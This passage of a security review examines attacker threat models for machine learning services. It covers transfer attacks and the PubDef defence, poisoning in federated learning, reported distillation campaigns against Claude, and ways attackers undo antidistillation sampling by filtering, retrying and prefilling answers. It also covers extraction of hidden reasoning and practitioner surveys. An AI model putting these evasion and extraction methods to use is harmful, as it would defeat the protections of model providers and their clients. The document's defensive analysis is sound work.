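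For common tasks, the attacker may not need to train anything, because someone has already published a suitable model. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) used 11 algorithms to make attacks on 24 public models for each of three image datasets. The best of these attacks reduced the accuracy of an undefended classifier to zero on all three datasets. An attacker with no training data could therefore defeat a service that recognises everyday objects. The skin company is probably safer for now, but that would change if a research group released a good skin classifier.

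### A defence designed for one kind of attacker

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef, a training method, to defend against an attacker with explicit limits. The attacker can read every public model for the same task and attack it with any known algorithm, but doesn't know the service's parameters or training data, can't train or fine-tune a model, and can't send the long series of queries that some attacks require. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that other measures, such as query limits and monitoring, can deal with those queries. They think this threat model fits malware detection and authentication particularly well, because a single failed attempt may expose the attacker.

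The usual defence against evasion is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer alters the training pictures to fool the current model, then trains the model to classify them correctly. The resulting model resists even attackers who can read its parameters, but is much less accurate on ordinary pictures. PubDef instead trains on pictures altered to fool public models.

1. The developer sorts the public models into four groups by how their makers trained them: ordinary training, two varieties of adversarial training, and training to tolerate corrupted pictures.
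2. It picks one model from each group. For two of the datasets, Sitawarin and colleagues found too few public models of one variety and used three groups.
3. It alters every training picture to fool each chosen model, using a single attack algorithm. It has to do this only once, before training begins.
4. It trains its own model on the original pictures together with the altered ones.

Sitawarin and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an algorithm, and the company picks a defence. In a small version with four public models, the company first chose among four classifiers, each trained to resist attacks from one of the public models. When both sides chose optimally, the company's accuracy averaged 73.0%. A single classifier trained on all four attacks achieved between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy against each.

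The full test used all 264 combinations of public model and algorithm. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures and against whichever of these attacks worked best.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
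| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

By assuming a weaker attacker, the company gets a model that is more accurate on ordinary pictures and harder for that attacker to fool. PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, but its protection extended to the others. The most effective of these lowered its accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the attacks resemble each other more than researchers had thought.

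The choice of public models still matters a lot. When Sitawarin and colleagues left out the model trained on corrupted pictures, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves. Leaving out one variety of adversarially trained model lowered it to 60.1%. PubDef's protection therefore depends on how well a company guesses which public models attackers will use, and someone could publish a new kind of model after the company has finished training.

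### Outside PubDef's assumptions

If an attacker can read the parameters, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 0%. This rules it out for a model that runs inside a phone app, where a determined client could extract the parameters.

On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no surrogate model but can send many queries. The attacker repeatedly changes one picture and keeps the changes that move the service's scores towards a wrong answer. They combined each model with an existing defence that adds random noise, which makes the attacker's score comparisons less reliable.

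| Defence | Ordinary pictures | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef gives almost no protection after 1,000 queries. Adding noise makes it slightly better than adversarial training, but leaves it 7.4 points less accurate than the undefended model on ordinary pictures. PubDef's loss of accuracy is therefore small only if the company has another way to stop series of queries that reduces accuracy less.

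Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a well-financed attacker could train its own surrogate and perhaps get past PubDef, but they didn't test this. A company could hardly rely on attackers lacking the money, because the 5,000 queries that Raj and Varma's attacker needed to closely copy a CIFAR-10 classifier would cost about $6 at Google Cloud's listed prices. The effect on PubDef remains unknown, since attacks may not transfer from a copy even if it agrees with the original on ordinary pictures.

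### Looking for series of similar queries

Sitawarin and colleagues also suggest monitoring for many-query attacks, which send the service hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A detector can store a short summary of each recent query, compare each new query with the stored ones, and raise an alarm when it finds too many close matches.

This approach doesn't require a guess about the attacker's data, since an attacker with real clinic photographs has to send as many variations as one with pictures from the web. But it assumes that attacks need many similar queries and that honest clients rarely send them. The second assumption is doubtful for the skin company. A patient who photographs the same mole every week for a year sends 52 similar pictures, and dermatologists encourage people to check their moles regularly. Matching only nearly identical pictures would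 cause fewer false alarms, but the detector would also detect fewer attacks.

Detectors for manipulated inputs did very well in early tests, but those tests mostly used attacks that weren't designed with detection in mind. When researchers later adapted their attacks to the detectors, they found much less protection. A company should therefore give little weight to a detection rate unless the attacker in the test knew about the detector.

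Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss a transfer attack that uses a single picture. PubDef covers that case if the picture comes from a public model. If the attacker has trained its own surrogate, neither defence is designed to stop the attack. The detector looks for a series of near-copies, and the pictures used to train a surrogate are too varied to form one.

### Clients who supply training data

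If the company trains on what clients send, an attacker can also try to damage the model itself, which security researchers call poisoning. Paying specialists to label the pictures gives only limited protection, because some poisoning attacks don't require control over the labels. Suciu and colleagues designed one such attack. They needed altered Android apps that a malware-scanning service would still label harmless. When they altered apps that the service had considered harmless, 89% of the altered versions kept that label.

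Clients have more control in federated learning, where training happens on their own devices. The server sends the current model to some clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server averages the changes they send back. Google uses this to improve word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A hostile client can either train on false data or break into the software and send any change it likes. The second attack is more powerful but requires control of the device.

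In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the share of hostile clients assumed in earlier research with the share they considered plausible, for attacks that aim to reduce a model's overall accuracy. Earlier papers had assumed 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the plausible maximum at 0.1% for clients who supply false data and 0.01% for those who send false changes to the model. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones and 100,000 phones, respectively. At their estimate of about $25 for a cheap device, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million.

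At these lower shares, the attacks did much less damage. Earlier papers had claimed that a single hostile client could stop a model from learning if the server simply averaged the changes. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with simple averaging, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. False changes from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.4% on shopping records. Their paper gives conflicting figures for a third dataset, of handwritten characters, with losses between 2 and 10 points.

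Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even simple averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems too generous, since the model of shopping records lost nine points to one hostile client in 10,000. The result also depends on how many clients the server selects in each round. If it selects $n$ clients at random and a share $M$ of all clients is hostile, the chance of selecting at least one hostile client is

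$$1-(1-M)^n.$$

With $M=0.01\%$ and 50 clients per round, the chance of selecting at least one hostile client in a round is about 0.5%. The tests used 25 to 50 clients per round, but Shejwalkar and colleagues say that real systems may select up to 5,000, which raises the chance to 39%. They also found that, with simple averaging, one hostile client who sends a large enough change can prevent any further learning. They measured damage by the model's best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined halfway through training could still score well.

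Their case for a simple defence, norm-bounding, is stronger. The server measures the overall size of each client's change and shrinks any that exceeds a limit, so no single client can have an outsized effect. With this rule or a more elaborate one, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point even when 1% of clients were hostile. Limiting how many records each client can contribute also made false data largely harmless.

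The plausible shares come from surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody measured them on a real system. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems but perhaps also had a reason to think them safe. The paper's analysis assumes that the service already prevents people from creating large numbers of fake accounts, and it doesn't test attacks that target particular inputs, which can succeed without lowering overall accuracy.

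The percentages also don't carry over to small services. If 20,000 people contributed photographs to the skin company's model, 0.1% of them would be 20 accounts, which one person could open in an afternoon. If the company trained the model jointly with its dozen clinics, a single hostile clinic would make up 8% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberately false changes unlikely among organisations that have signed contracts and maintain their software professionally. The low percentages for phones would not apply to the clinics, so the company would be relying on its contracts and the clinics' security.

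## What do clients of language model services have?

Clients of a language model service can write whatever they like in a prompt, so limits on what they control give the company little protection. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, and an attacker needs similar text to find out whether a particular document was in it. But an attacker who wants to copy the model is usually after one skill, such as programming, so the company has to guess whether clients have prompts that make the model use that skill. It matters much less whether those prompts resemble the training text.

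For common skills, public collections contain thousands of suitable prompts. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) uses 10,000 prompts in a copying experiment: 3,000 competition mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. It describes attackers who copy a model's abilities with a few thousand queries, for tens of dollars. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) says instead that good prompts are costly to produce in large numbers. The two papers are probably about different skills. Anyone can download school mathematics problems, but a realistic software job, in which the model has to read an existing program, change it and run the tests, takes much more work to set up.

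### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its language model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies collected over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
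|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. These resellers spread their customers' requests over large networks of fake accounts and open a new account whenever Anthropic bans one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. The regional limit may have made the attackers harder to spot, because it sent them to businesses that specialise in running many accounts.

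Many of the prompts looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the client asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt was suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic relied mostly on information about the accounts, including internet addresses, payment methods and technical details of the requests. It says these details led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared MiniMax's traffic with its product plans, and saw nearly half of that traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

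Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accused and cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

OpenAI has since alleged, in a February memorandum to the US Congress that Libon and colleagues cite, that DeepSeek hid its queries behind third-party services. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and three other companies of copying Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), contains at least one mistake. It dates DeepSeek's data collection for two of its models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released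 in August 2025, among the sources.

China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also raises the objection that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models on pirated books and articles taken from the web. This objection is about fairness and doesn't settle whether the campaigns happened as Anthropic describes.

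### Exchanges per account

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives a mean of about 670. This mean does not show that a limit of, say, 1,000 exchanges per account would have been useless, or that a limit of 300 would have stopped more than half of the copying.

If every account sent 667 exchanges, a limit of 1,000 per account would have blocked none of them. If instead 20,000 accounts sent 100 each and the other 4,000 sent 3,500 each, the total would still be 16 million and the mean 667. The limit would then have blocked 10 million exchanges, unless the attackers had moved them to 10,000 new accounts.

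Anthropic's own figures suggest that the accounts differed a lot. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's mean was above 3,400, at least five times the overall figure. The mean also includes accounts that Anthropic closed early, which might otherwise have sent far more. It doesn't count the unrelated requests that resellers sent through the same accounts, which would have used up part of any limit.

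Anthropic also did not say how long the February campaigns lasted, which matters because a limit usually applies per day or per month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that accuses seven Chinese companies, gives more detail about later campaigns. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives figures from a letter that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June. The averages below are calculated from the figures in these two sources.

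| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Mean per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

The Zhipu row assumes that the 273 accounts Anthropic mentions sent all of those exchanges. Even so, the range is wide. A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have reduced Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day but might not have affected Moonshot's. A limit low enough to affect Moonshot would make the service useless to programmers, whose software can send dozens of requests in an hour.

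These are also only the campaigns that Anthropic noticed, and its counts can change. The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If the June letter was complete, at least 122 million of them came in the 56 days after 5 June, and Alibaba's traffic more than tripled from 640,000 exchanges a day to about 2.2 million. Otherwise, Anthropic later found accounts that it had missed.

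### Prompts from other people's customers

The September report describes companies that took prompts from their own customers, a source rarely considered in copying experiments. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed requests from its customers to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from people using certain programming tools. Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and later sent them to Claude.

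An attacker that runs a popular service therefore already has a large supply of realistic prompts, which Libon and colleagues consider costly. Because ordinary programmers wrote these prompts, the attacker's query distribution, Q, is also close to the honest-client distribution, B. A detector that compares incoming text with past honest text would find little difference, so the company has to rely on accounts, payments and network addresses.

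Some attackers obtain a model's responses without sending queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service, apparently to collect its users' conversations. When a company buys transcripts, its query budget is irrelevant, because other people have already sent the queries for their own purposes.

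Uren reports that resellers give people in China access to Claude for as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. They can afford this partly because they collect free sign-up credits, share one subscription among several users and sell the logs to companies that want to copy the model. The official price is therefore a poor guide to what an exchange costs an attacker. Identity checks also have limits, since some agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass them.

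Anthropic says that in its own research, copies gained significant ability from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many. If that's right, a defence that blocks most of an attacker's queries may still let through enough for a copy to gain significant ability.

### Describing an attacker in three parts

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence against distillation can be judged only against a stated attacker, which they describe by three things.

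- The query budget, which they write as $Q$ (not to be confused with the query distribution).
- The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts that it has.
- The interface profile, $P$ (again not the training distribution), describes what the service lets clients send, what the company does to an answer before returning it, and what clients get back.

Earlier tests treated the prompt and query budgets as one number, because their attackers sent each prompt once. A real attacker with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 queries can send every prompt twice, or send most of them once and retry the difficult ones. An attacker with more prompts than queries has to choose which prompts to send. Libon and colleagues don't count anything the attacker does on its own computers against either budget, including training the copy and cleaning up the answers, because the company can't limit it.

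The interface profile covers details that a company may not think of as security decisions. Some services allow prefilling, where the client writes the start of the answer and the model continues it. DeepSeek offers this, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many services used to return the probability of each token and have since restricted this. A test result can therefore go out of date when the company changes a setting, even if attackers learn nothing new.

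However, the data budget is only a count of prompts. A million prompts about cooking would be a large budget but of little use for copying a model's programming skill. A company that uses this scheme still has to assess how well the attacker's prompts suit the skill the attacker wants to copy.

### Choosing words that harm a copy

Libon and colleagues tested their scheme on antidistillation sampling, a defence that Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in 2025. A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service picks one at random according to these probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would make a copy worse.

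1. The company takes a small model of its own, the proxy, to stand in for the attacker's copy. It measures the proxy's error on some task and calculates the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters $\phi$ would increase the error fastest.
2. It makes two versions of the proxy. One has moved a small distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction and is slightly worse at the task, and the other has moved the opposite way.
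3. Whenever the service is about to write a token, both versions calculate how likely they consider each candidate.
4. The service raises the probability of tokens that the worse version favours.

Training a copy on a token makes the copy more likely to produce it. If the worse version favours that token, the training tends to push the copy's parameters in the same harmful direction. According to Ullah and Khojasteh, the company asks whether the copy would get worse if it gave each candidate token a slightly higher probability.

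For a candidate token $y$, the company estimates the harm as

$$\widehat\Delta(y)=\frac{\log p_{\phi+\varepsilon g}(y)-\log p_{\phi-\varepsilon g}(y)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where the two probabilities come from the two versions of the proxy. If $p(y)$ is the service's own probability, it then picks from new probabilities that are proportional to

$$p(y)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\widehat\Delta(y)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a standard setting that controls how random the answers are, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. When $\lambda=0$, the service behaves normally.

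Suppose $\tau=1$ and the model gives a sensible word a probability of 98% and an odd word 2%. If $\lambda\widehat\Delta$ is 0 for the sensible word and 3 for the odd one, the odd word's weight grows by a factor of $e^3\approx 20$, and its probability rises to 29%. If the odd word had started at 0.01%, its probability would have risen to only 0.2%. The defence therefore changes an answer mainly where the model is uncertain. Ullah and Khojasteh found that this makes it unsuitable for image classifiers, which are usually highly confident. At one setting for CIFAR-100, the unmodified method lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 points and the service's by 12.2.

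### How the verdict depends on the attacker

Savani and colleagues tested the defence on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Their attacker sent each of 5,231 problems once and trained a copy on the answers as received. When the defence was strong enough to lower the service's accuracy from about 90% to 70%, the copy's accuracy fell by about 40%. The copy then did worse than it had before training on the answers, so a sensible attacker would have discarded them.

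Libon and colleagues kept the same models and problems, and tested five strengths of the defence up to that level. They first let the attacker clean up the answers. The defence often makes the model repeat itself. In one answer, the model correctly worked out that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then wrote line after line of "xD". Deleting such repetitions with a simple program made the answers useful at all five strengths, meaning that training on them improved the copy. The attacker needs no extra queries to do this, and no knowledge of how the defence works.

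They then let the attacker retry problems that the service had got wrong, up to twice each. Without extra queries, this helped little because each retry left another problem unasked. With at least twice as many queries as problems, the copy recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three lowest strengths.

Finally, the attacker could begin every answer with the word "First", which raised the copy's accuracy by about another five points. With the larger query budgets, the copy recovered nearly everything at all five strengths. After a sensible first word, the model's predictions for the following words are more certain, which leaves the defence less room to change those words.

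Libon and colleagues argue that the defence itself makes honest clients query more than once, in answer to the objection that a company would never allow four queries per problem. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of being right, an honest client would need $1/0.7\approx1.4$ attempts on average, and more if some problems are much harder than others. They propose giving the attacker as many queries as an honest client would need to get every problem right. This number grows with the strength of the defence, and at the higher strengths it was enough for a nearly complete recovery. Their estimate of it is on the low side, because it leaves out problems that the service couldn't solve in 16 attempts.

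Retrying works only if the attacker can tell which answers are wrong. GSM8K includes the correct answers, and an attacker can often test a computer program by running it, but has no such check for a legal argument or an essay. The experiment also covers only one defence, small models and one kind of problem, so it doesn't show that every altered answer is easy to repair. It does show how much a test result can depend on what the tester assumes about the attacker. A company that read only the original test would think the defence made copying pointless, but the defence would give it almost no protection if it allowed prefilling.

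### Nine defences against a simple attacker

Jiang's DistillGuard explicitly assumes a simple attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on every answer without checking it. Its results are closer to an upper bound on how effective a defence is, not a lower bound as Jiang says, since attackers who filter or retry can only do better. Stronger attackers should therefore defeat any defence that fails this test, and may defeat some that pass.

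The service's model was Qwen3-14B, and the attacker trained a smaller public model from the same family. Jiang tested nine defences: three strengths of paraphrasing, deliberately wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of prompts, two limits on the length of answers, and removing the working so that clients get only the result. Testing each copy on mathematics, programming and conversation gave 27 results.

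Only one of the 27 shows a large effect. Without the working, the copy solved 31.4% of the mathematics problems, down from 67.8% with no defence. In the other 26 cases, the copy scored between 93% and 102.6% of its score with no defence. The strongest paraphrasing seemed to improve its mathematics slightly, to 69.4%. Wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered its conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. With those wrong answers, it also solved four more of the 164 programming problems, but this is probably chance.

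The test may understate what some defences can do. The attacker's model could already solve mathematics problems and write programs before it was trained on any of the service's answers. If it learned little from them, a defence had little to prevent, and the copy would have scored well under almost any defence. The comparison with an undefended copy can't separate what the model learned from what it could already do.

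The one success is also uncertain. Training on final results alone may have taught the copy to skip the intermediate steps, in which case an attacker could avoid much of the loss by having its own model write them. Honest clients would also lose something, because someone who asks for help with a proof usually wants to see the proof.

### Protecting the reasoning

Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is particularly useful for training a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary of it instead. According to Anthropic, several of the accused companies still found ways to make Claude reveal the full text. One of them tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. This attacker tested the defence, which neither Jiang's attacker nor Savani and colleagues' did.

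Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the protections the company announced in October 2026 have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes these protections as controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

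This is again the company's own estimate, and it can only include extraction that Anthropic recognises. If an attacker found a method that Anthropic didn't notice, the figure would look better. Even a 90% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have left about 15 million, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns together. Tom's Hardware also points out that purchases of other people's conversations are hard to stop, because the conversations come from legitimate accounts.

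The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate at less than 0.1%. That is far lower than the rates of the filters for pictures, but if only one request in 1,000 were hostile, about half of the blocked requests could still come from honest clients. Those clients may have to pay for the blocked requests despite getting no answer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

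## What access do outsiders have to deployed systems?

Anthropic's figures describe one company that caught its attackers and chose to publish what it knew. Grosse and colleagues asked people who build more ordinary systems what access outsiders have to them. Between April and July 2023 they recruited 271 practitioners through social media, Slack groups and personal contacts, and 201 answered every question. Each participant picked one project and described who could access its training data, parameters, inputs and outputs.

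| What third parties can access | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs only | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries, but not outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the parameters | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | 3.4% |
| Participant skipped at least one question | 25.1% |

The most common arrangement is ordinary black-box access, which the skin company's clients have. Excluding participants who skipped a question, it accounts for 44% of projects, and another 34% are completely closed. For training data alone, 71.6% of participants reported that outsiders had no access, and 6.6% reported that the data was public.

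The combination of access an outsider has determines which attacks they could attempt. Outsiders had the access needed for black-box evasion in 34.6% of projects, for model extraction in 35.3% and for membership inference in 37.3%. Only 4.1% gave them the access needed for white-box evasion. Even with the necessary access, an attack may fail because the attacker lacks suitable data.

Some projects accept queries without returning outputs. A spam filter, for example, may process every message without showing the sender the result, so an attacker has to prepare the message on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the filter. In about 10% of projects, outsiders see outputs but can't choose the inputs. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on copying models from such outputs. Companies copy models in roughly this way when they buy transcripts of other people's conversations with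 Claude.

### Query limits

Grosse and colleagues compared the limits in their survey with the number of queries that published attacks need.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that need this many (of 11) | Extraction papers that need this many (of 40) | Participants whose models allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (probably fewer than 10) | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
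| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of participants didn't answer. "None" probably means fewer than 10 queries, because that was the lowest option in the printed questionnaire. Companies mostly allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while 25 of the 40 extraction papers need between 100 and 100,000. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical query budgets.

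This conclusion is too strong for a company that sells answers. An attack that needs 5,000 queries, like the one Raj and Varma tested, also works on a service with no query limit. It would be possible against 17–24% of all the models in the survey. Among models that allow at least 10 queries, the range rises to 38–54%, and 35% of those models have no limit.

For evasion, the comparison also mixes two units. The papers count queries per altered input, as a chart in the survey's conference slides, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), shows, while survey respondents reported how many queries a third party could make over the model's whole lifetime. Under a lifetime limit of 500, an attacker whose method takes 500 queries per input could alter one input and would then have to stop or open another account.

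Even a low query limit may not protect a simple model. In the survey, 27.2% of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 100 features. If such a model is a logistic regression that returns its confidence, Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving method can copy it with 11 to 101 queries. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of features and the number of queries allowed, so there is no sign that companies with simple models set stricter limits.

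The questionnaire had no questions about what a query costs or how many accounts one person can open. A participant whose service allows 100 queries per account would presumably have chosen a low number, even if one attacker could open thousands of accounts.

### Training data that comes from public sources

Poisoning papers assume the attacker can alter a certain share of the training data. Many of them study backdoors, which make a model misclassify only inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. Grosse and colleagues compared the shares assumed in these papers with the share of training data their participants took from public sources, such as the internet.

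| Share of the training data | Poisoning papers in which attackers alter this share (of 17) | Backdoor papers in which attackers alter this share (of 32) | Participants who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | at most 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | at most 30.3% |

Another 20.7% didn't answer. The last two figures are upper limits, because the answers in the questionnaire didn't match the ranges in the table. Researchers most often study attackers who alter 10% to 30% of the data, the range the fewest participants reported.

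Public sources give outsiders a way to influence data that a company considers inaccessible. If the skin company collects photographs from a public website, an attacker can upload altered ones there without access to the company's computers. Among participants who called their training data inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters.

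The public share is only an upper limit on what one attacker can alter. If the skin company took 40% of its photographs from 1,000 websites, in equal numbers, an attacker who ran one of them would control 0.04% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues also don't know how carefully companies check public data before using it. Attackers who can alter 10% of a training set are therefore probably much rarer than the table suggests.

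For copying and membership inference, the attacker only has to download the data. If a company took three quarters of its training records from a public collection, any client could hold most of the actual training set, the fifth level of data access, even if the company truthfully reports that nobody outside has access to its files.

Grosse and colleagues asked who can access a company's own copy of its data, not how easily someone could collect similar data elsewhere. So the 71.6% figure is weak evidence about how many attackers have data for the same task or from P.

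Public models raise a similar problem. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, and only 24.3% used no such models. If the original model is public, an attacker who wants to copy the fine-tuned version can start from the same network.

### Do paying clients count as third parties?

Participants could choose between "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" and "not accessible at all" for training data and parameters. Grosse and colleagues define a third party as anyone, and they count both clients and employees as people who have access within a company. A client who has to register and log in would therefore fall under access control.

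The paper does not report how many participants chose "under access control". Its breakdown of access combinations has only two categories, access and no access, and these account for nearly everyone who answered. The researchers probably counted access-controlled data and models as closed.

The survey question on query limits is about what "a third party" can do, and participants had to decide whether that includes customers. An engineer at the skin company could have answered "unconstrained", because anyone with a credit card can sign up, or "fewer than 10", because nobody can send a photograph without an account. The survey may therefore count some services as closed even though they sell answers to thousands of clients. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of models that outsiders can't query (36.5% and 48.1%).

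The survey's figures are best read as a rough lower limit on what clients can do. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that participants could describe only the channels they knew about, so real exposure may be higher. The figures are rough because they are self-reported, and the questionnaire told participants that educated guesses were enough for the questions about numbers.

Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6% for their survey, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited volunteers from online groups and their own contacts. More than three quarters of the participants worked for companies with headquarters in Europe or North America. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey leaves out most companies that build products on somebody else's language model. The survey is now three years old, and many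 more companies have started building such products since.

These problems have less effect on one result, which is that the access companies gave had no significant correlation with how much the participants knew about security or AI security. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model, the application or the industry. If they are right, a company can estimate its clients' access better from its sales contracts than from its security policy.

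### Attacks that practitioners fear or report

Other studies of practitioners mostly record worries and experiences. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would harm them most. Poisoning received ten votes, model extraction six, membership inference three and evasion two. Only three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems, and 22 said they lacked the tools to do so.

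These votes measure the harm organisations imagine, not the access attackers have, so an organisation could fear poisoning even if no outsider could alter its data. The sample also left out startups and consisted mostly of organisations in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity and healthcare. Ten of the 28 bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make the algorithms robust. Clients may therefore be relying on a provider for security that the provider expects them to handle.

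Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described an attack on machine learning. The rest described data breaches and other conventional attacks, or gave too little detail to classify. Three of the five attacks were evasion, but in two of those, both involving self-driving cars, the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors deliberately. In one of the two poisoning cases, workers sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared automation would replace them.

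None of the five described model extraction or membership inference. This isn't good evidence that these attacks are rare, because companies may not notice them, whereas it is hard to overlook a self-driving car misreading a road sign.

One participant had seen users test different comments to find out what triggered a filter for abuse and spam, then share the results with each other. Another worried that clients would reverse-engineer the company's models, and a third that clients could learn about their competitors from the models. Participants who dismissed an attack often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data. This was the most common reason for not worrying about poisoning, though some of them may have overlooked public sources.

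Misunderstandings could affect all of these surveys, and respondents are unlikely to report attacks they have never heard of. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an interview study, practitioners often confused machine learning security with unrelated threats. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites another study in which 24% of practitioners had heard of none of four common attacks, including evasion and poisoning.

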